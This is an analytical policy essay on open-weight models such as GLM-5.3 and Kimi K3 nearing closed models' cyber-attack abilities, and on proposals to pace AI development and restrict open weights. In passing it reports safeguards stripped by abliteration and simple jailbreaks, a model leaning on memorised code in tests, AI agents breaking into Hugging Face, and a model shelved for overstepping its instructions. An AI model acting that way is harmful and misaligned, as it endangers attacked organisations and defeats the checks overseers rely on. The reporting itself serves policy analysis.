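On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They had tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six.

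Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks after its announcement on 14 August. If it kept to that schedule, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on this test a little under five months after Anthropic announced it. That was faster than Anthropic had expected. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the company thought others would develop such models within six to twelve months. In the same article, from July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said "Nothing open-weight is close to that", referring to Mythos's ability to generate exploits. He was probably right about GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 came out only weeks later.

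The evidence from long attacks is less favourable to open models. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with AISI's April results, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

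| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models by July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish one complete attack from three, so the average number of steps is more informative. By that measure, K3 was just ahead of Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older, and clearly behind Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result the test measures. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

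GLM-5.3 might do better than K3 on The Last Ones. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 other multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, and closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. None of these results compares GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview.

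Broader estimates of the lag also differ. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, CAISI's estimate of four months gives April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months gives January or February, when Mythos Preview was at most in internal use. It is therefore fair to say that an open model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws by the end of August, but these results don't establish that any open model had matched it at attacking a whole network by December.

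A newer open model isn't always better at cyberattacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within the expected period, but Moonshot had trained it without cybersecurity data.

GLM-5.3 may have done better on some tests because it remembered code from training. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered. Irregular had seen this in closed models too, so it makes all the scores less reliable but doesn't necessarily change the lag. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, since it sells closed models and the result supports its case for restricting them. But it was also admitting that a much cheaper competitor had nearly matched a model it had described as exceptional.

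### What defenders could do with the time

Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users are safe from a flaw only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the update. If defenders take 30 days to find a flaw, the software's developer takes 60 days to fix it, and customers take another 60 days to install the update, the whole process takes 150 days. That is slightly longer than the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch AI has also found that GLM-5.3 can turn a security fix into a working attack if developers publish the fix before users receive the update.

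Organisations outside Glasswing also had much less time to prepare, because withholding a model gives defenders more time only if they can use it. Anthropic didn't widen access to Mythos 5, the successor, until August, so security teams that got it then had weeks at most before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

AISI warned in April that more models with Mythos Preview's abilities were likely. It and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre largely advise organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in defence. Organisations can improve basic security without access to a restricted model, and doing so should help most in the weakly protected networks that models can already attack.

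### Why nobody can take the weights back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and improve its safeguards when someone gets around them. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and run it in private, and the developer can't restrict those copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

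The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't worded that way. GLM-5.3 was no more restrictive and refused nothing in Irregular's tests.

Users can also remove refusals by changing the weights. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with a technique called abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Without changing the weights, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

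Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used the two weeks before the public release for security checks and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

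Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Verification also works only while Z.ai controls access to the model. Once Z.ai publishes the weights, any limits have to be built into them, and users can try to remove those limits.

The harm so far is harder to judge than the capability. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon says that criminals can now download GLM-5.2 instead of buying special hacking models or stolen access to closed ones. But another researcher, Baker, told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now", and that most attackers still lack the skill to use AI at scale. Both comments date from June, before GLM-5.3.

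### Open models as defensive tools

Defenders can download the same weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai had released the model less than a month earlier. A company under attack may prefer an open model because it can analyse its records without sending them to an outside provider, and no provider can block the work or withdraw the model halfway through.

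Open models also make it cheaper to look for flaws. Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 on a common type of mistake, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. It scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and Anthropic's best coding agent in the test scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found, roughly an eighth as much as leading closed models. Dennison said the software around the model, which points it at the right parts of a program, mattered more than the choice of model.

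Even small open models can do part of this work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company AISLE gave eight models code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight recognised the flaw, including OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b. This was much easier than finding the flaw in an entire operating system, because someone had already selected the right code. On another of Anthropic's examples, one open model worked out the whole attack, while another classified the faulty code as safe.

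Open weights also help researchers, and AISI says some of its own work on how models function requires them. Outside evaluators can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and publish its findings without the kind of permission METR needed from Anthropic.

People who accept these benefits still disagree about whether they outweigh the risks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

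The answer probably depends on what a given model is good at. GLM-5.2 was good at finding some kinds of flaw but much weaker at exploiting them, so it offered a lot to defenders, who mostly need to find and fix their mistakes. GLM-5.3 is far better at exploitation. Defenders can use that to check which flaws are dangerous, but attackers can also use it for the exploitation work that GLM-5.2 often couldn't do.

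## Slowing down with open models close behind: pause commitments and the September 2026 proposals

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for safety work. With a six-month lead, it can take two months to test a new model and fix the problems it finds, and still be four months ahead. If the lead is only one month, the same work would put the lab a month behind its closest rival.

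A rival's open-weight model shortens a laboratory's lead just as a closed one does, and users can also remove the open model's safeguards. Once a downloadable model matches the ability of the laboratory's model, the laboratory's safety fixes make only its own model safer.

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both added provisions about competitors to their safety policies, and many of their employees were asking for a way to slow down together.

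### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of danger. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

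This clause writes the marginal-risk argument into policy. An open-weight release is an obvious trigger if the model is dangerous enough to count as high-risk, even if it is not close to OpenAI's best. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause for cyber abilities so far. It launched GPT-6 Astra with a block on advanced cyber tasks in September 2026, days after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3.

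Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Many readers had understood earlier versions as a promise to pause, alone if necessary, when safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to holding back only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, from July.

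*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research". The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a very costly pause.

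Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned in earlier versions that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that they were binding.

Open-weight developers probably have less influence on Anthropic's promise than on OpenAI's. A significant lead is measured against the closest competitor, which for Anthropic has usually been OpenAI or Google. A developer three to six months behind would become the closest competitor only if the closed laboratories all slowed down together, the subject of the proposals of summer and autumn 2026.

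### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to slow automated AI research in case they are ever needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

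Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the full text of the letter, which mentions neither China nor open-weight models. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI said it wanted to work on the tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community".

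By one count in Zvi's post, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter is better evidence of senior people's views than of general opinion inside the companies. None of the prominent signatories Zvi lists is from a Chinese developer.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the letter understated the danger and doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) focused on how hard it is for any one lab to slow down alone. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs not to wait for the federal government. In a letter published by the New York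 State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further than the July letter and called for AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

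Amodei thinks a pause would have been of little use in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are capable enough for that research. He argued that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needs government help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law.

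Amodei's main constraint is China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures he asked for, which include withholding advanced chips from China, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation.

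He doesn't object to open weights as such. In July he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. But the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so in practice his limit on pacing depends largely on how close behind they are.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected for the opposite reason, calling the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

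### How long a pause could last

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points behind closed ones on its Capabilities Index between January and May 2026. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If the leading laboratories stopped completely, open developers improving at that pace would close the gap in about six and a half months.

Amodei isn't proposing a complete stop, but a partial slowdown wouldn't gain the leaders any more time than a stop would. Suppose the leaders are G points ahead, both groups gain g points a year, and the leaders then slow to fg, where f is less than 1. The followers draw level after G/(g(1 − f)) years. At full speed, the leaders would have made the same progress in a fraction f of that time, so the slowdown gains them G/g years, whatever f is. At half speed, for example, the followers take 13 months to draw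 level. The leaders do six and a half months' worth of work in that time, so they gain six and a half months.

On these assumptions, an extra year is about twice what the lead allows, and two years is almost four times.

The estimate of six and a half months is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which corresponds to five and a half to nine and a half months. How fast open models improve matters at least as much. The best open score in Epoch's table rose from 142.2 for the updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025 to 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, or about 10.5 points a year. At that rate, open models would take nine months to close an 8-point gap. Measured from a strong Qwen model released in July 2025, the pace is about 8 points a year, and closing the gap would take a year.

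Unreleased models add to the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, starts from an average of about seven months by which Chinese models lag American ones. It adds two months, the writer's personal estimate, because American laboratories keep their best models internal for longer, while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out.

### If followers lose their teachers or their chips

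Followers' progress depends partly on learning from closed models, and if the leaders stop, there are no new ones to learn from. The simple calculation ignores this and assumes that followers would keep moving just as fast.

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the think tank IFP that American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also wait for training data and practice tasks to become cheaper.

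The effect of a pause depends on how the benefit of distillation changes as followers get closer. Distillation might always halve the gap that followers' own methods would leave. Followers start 13 months behind with their own methods alone, and distillation would reduce that to 6.5 months. Six months into a pause, they would be seven months behind without distillation and 3.5 months behind with it. They would catch up only after 13 months, because a student model gains less from distillation as it approaches its teacher's capabilities.

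A chip shortage would slow the followers further. Reuters' source expected Moonshot to put out major releases half as often if it lost its foreign computing providers. If a shortage halved every follower's pace, the waits would double.

| Assumption about the followers | Time until they reach the leaders' present level |
|---|---|
| They keep up the frontier's recent pace | About 6.5 months |
| The same pace, but distillation recovers only half of the remaining distance | 13 months |
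| Half the pace, because they lack chips | 13 months |
| Both | 26 months |

Amodei's "extra year or two" is therefore possible only if the followers depend heavily on distillation, lose access to chips, or both. That would explain why he combined a call to slow down with demands for stricter controls on China.

The 26 months should be treated as an optimistic limit. It is based on the assumption that every serious follower is Chinese and short of chips, but Meta and Amazon also publish weights and have plenty of computing power. American law could require these two companies to slow down too, as long as it covered developers that were still months behind. Followers could also speed up by using AI in their research, including models the leaders already sell.

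The case for a long pause is especially weak in coding, where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Laboratories can hide a model's reasoning, but ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes, and a developer can run the code to check it. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and the American lead in it could run out sooner than the general index suggests.

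The leaders could slow down without stopping by giving up some computing power. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and each doubling contributes equally, one doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then lose about a quarter of the lead that comes from it. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

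### Whether restraint is futile

Opponents of a unilateral slowdown argue that dangerous capabilities would arrive anyway. A closed laboratory might delay a model by six months to make it safe, only for an open-weight developer to release an equivalent model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The laboratory would have lost sales and influence, and the public would be no safer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Leavy (2026) states his view of the September essay in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

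GLM-5.3 is fairly good evidence for this side. It roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits within about five months, even though Z.ai could not have bought access to that model to train on its answers. Z.ai could still have learned from other closed models released in the meantime, so this doesn't show how fast Z.ai would have moved if all the leading laboratories had stopped.

The argument also assumes that catching up with the leaders is the same as passing them. Followers save effort by copying what already works, but they would lose that help once they caught up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing is worth a lead of one to two years. It concluded that the cost of safety work is too small to matter by comparison. This reasoning is more convincing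 for extra tests and safeguards than for a slowdown of a year or more, which could use up the whole lead.

Some critics question how much a lead in AI would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead, since it isn't clear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

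Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand to get further ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. She also rejects several supposed Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but can't turn it into AI progress without advanced chips.

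Qian lists using AI to speed up AI research as one way to enlarge the lead, alongside export controls and measures against distillation. If the leaders moved at twice the followers' pace for a year, they would gain another 14 or 15 points, which would allow a later pause to last about a year longer. But this approach would speed up the process that Amodei wants to slow.

On balance, open competition limits how long the leaders can hold back, but a short pause can still be useful. Several months is enough time to repair a known fault. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions and had a replacement on sale within two months, while Kimi K3 was freely available. Several months is much less likely to be enough for the broader research Amodei has in mind, unless the followers slow down too.

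### What a slowdown does to the public gap

A pause in development narrows the gap between public and internal capabilities by holding the internal frontier still. If a laboratory's best internal model is three months ahead of its product and the laboratory stops training, the gap disappears once it releases that model. An open-weight release narrows the gap only if the model is better than what the public already has. Both can look the same on a chart of lags, but a pause gives the public no better model than it would have had anyway, and may delay the next one.

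Holding models back before release has the opposite effect. ChinaTalk treats this separately from pacing because the labs keep improving their models in the meantime. If American labs kept every model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true American lead would probably survive and might grow. Ordinary customers would be six months further behind the internal frontier.

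Anthropic began to do both in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

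For 14 days after training, it also bars any model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

At 14 to 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, or a fifth of the average gap to open-weight models. Pretraining is only one stage, so the delay may set Anthropic back by less. The delay slows Anthropic's internal progress, which tends to narrow the gap between its internal models and public ones. But the hold on releases widens that gap while Anthropic has a better model in-house, as it did when METR reported on its unreleased models earlier that month.

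Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's closest competitors had not slowed down as well. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic risks being overtaken by a closed rival well before an open-weight developer catches up.

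Zvi would have been willing to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. He also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, competition from China isn't his deciding objection.

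## The American debate on restricting open-weight models

Amodei's proposals would slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips and to the outputs of American models. In July 2026, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models themselves, including those American companies already used, but backed away within weeks. In early December, private companies in the United States could still use Chinese weights, and no federal rule required developers to seek approval before publishing their own weights.

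### The ban that officials discussed

A year earlier, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had said the government should encourage open models, because start-ups, researchers and companies with sensitive data benefit from models they can run themselves. It also argued that the models people build on could become global standards, and it wanted those models to be American. The plan proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power, and left developers to choose between open and closed release.

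Officials were more concerned about Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios. The article says this would have effectively required Americans to get a licence to access the laboratories' technology. That probably overstates the effect on published weights, because the list mainly controls what companies may export to a listed firm, and downloading a file from a public website is not an export to that firm.

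Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting open-weight models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports, citing the New York Times, that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They also discussed which models federal agencies could use. The White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

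Officials thought Chinese models could be risky to use, and they also accused the developers of building them with stolen American work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and on the same day the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Banning use of the models would do little to punish copying, because companies that run Moonshot's K3 only for themselves pay Moonshot nothing.

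After an outcry from technology companies, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Narrower limits on government use have more support. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. They had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which all use Chinese models, and concluded that American open-weight models could not match Chinese ones on price and performance.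 Both men will lose their chairmanships in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The companies made their case in an open letter dated 24 July, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. About two dozen companies and groups signed at first. By 2 August there were 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They include Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, which Axios calls the most prominent holdout (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

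Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which never mentions China, argues on economic grounds that open weights let a company use a cheaper model for easier work, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. It adds that competition then spreads from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications.

On security, the letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It also argues that more researchers can find and fix the faults of an open model, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter accepts that nobody can take back published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions", to base protections on harms that have occurred, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

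Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and DoorDash uses them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. The letter may still be right, but its 235 signatures are much weaker evidence than 235 independent opinions would be, because the companies that signed have similar interests.

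OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework.

Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not address either of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret. The other is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a capable model, and a ban on use by legitimate businesses is unlikely to cover them.

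He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. His position is compatible with the report of private lobbying, since a company can want restrictions on Chinese developers without wanting a ban on open weights. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

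Amodei agreed with much of the letter's economic case, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender can run the same model on its own code and fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

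The two sides therefore disagree mostly about timing. The signatories want evidence of harm before the government imposes restrictions, and Amodei wants tests before release. Evidence of harm comes too late to restrict a dangerous model, because copies are already in circulation. But tests measure what a model can do under artificial conditions, so requiring them could block a useful model over a harm that would never have happened.

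### Safety researchers and Chinese developers

Safety researchers who oppose some open releases usually don't object to all of them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an influential GovAI report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that some future models could be dangerous enough that developers should not publish the weights, at least at first. It suggests that developers could provide many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers special access or releasing a model in stages. The weakness of these alternatives is that the developer decides who gets access, as security teams outside Project Glasswing found in 2026.

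Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make the choice less stark by letting a developer leave out a dangerous ability and publish the rest. Moonshot tried a simpler method, removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the released model could still solve most of the hard security problems that an unrestricted version could.

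Chinese developers argue for openness mostly on practical grounds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage because others catch up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, and that publishing its work earned respect and attracted talented people. This argument is more persuasive for a developer that is behind than for one with a long lead to protect.

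*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes a more political argument. It says open source depends on sharing without barriers, and accuses Washington of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The article is better evidence of the Chinese government's position than of what developers think. Chinese developers don't always publish everything they have, as Moonshot's licence fees for large hosting companies and Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggest.

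### Voluntary tests for closed models

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told the leading companies at a private meeting that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models were exempt too. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so these accounts rely on unnamed people who knew about it.

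Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House AI review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that the government can get access to them up to 30 days before release. Companies and officials may disagree about what counts as state of the art. Open-weight models could come under review later if they make a breakthrough.

Testing closed models first makes some sense, since they usually reach a new level of danger earlier. The United States also can't make a Chinese company submit an unreleased model. But neither reason explains why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Meta, which can't fix a published model if it then does badly in testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave a more general reason, saying that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said the administration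 wanted to support American open-source AI.

Despite the exemption, the government can still test open models in other ways, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. American officials can use such tests to warn defenders, but they have no authority to stop Moonshot from publishing.

The framework could slightly shorten the measured lag. If a finished closed model has to wait 30 days for government testing, an open model released on schedule appears a month closer to the closed frontier without being any better. A company can avoid most of this delay by letting the government test the model while it finishes its own checks.

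### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would support American open models without restricting foreign ones. It would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models and work with companies to remove them, according to a press release from its sponsor's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also publish assessments of foreign adversaries' models, covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models.

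A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September. It then needed approval from the full committee and both chambers, followed by the president's signature, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Even if it became law, it would affect the open frontier only indirectly, by bringing American developers more customers and giving some buyers a reason to avoid Chinese models.

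The FRONTIER Act could matter more. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. These duties depend on what a system can do, so a sufficiently capable open-weight model from an American company might be covered. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

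Business lobbying continued on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government offer American laboratories protection from antitrust law in exchange for publishing model weights. The laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk tests.

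The proposal is meant to fix two problems. American companies publish weights too irregularly for developers to plan around the next release, and the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models. Chinese models are also less secure in some tests. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone doesn't explain the weakness. An American replacement would better protect ordinary businesses, but it wouldn't stop attackers, who can remove an open model's refusals.

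A scheduled release advances the open frontier only if the delay is shorter than the time open models already take to catch up. Claude Fable 5, for example, went on sale on 9 June 2026. With a six-month delay, Anthropic would have published an open version on 9 December. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's score on Raschka's index by 4 November, so by that measure the open version would have come a month too late to advance the frontier. With a three-month delay, it would have come out on 9 September, eight weeks before K3.1 Pro. Open models are eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, so on those even a six-month delay would advance the open frontier.

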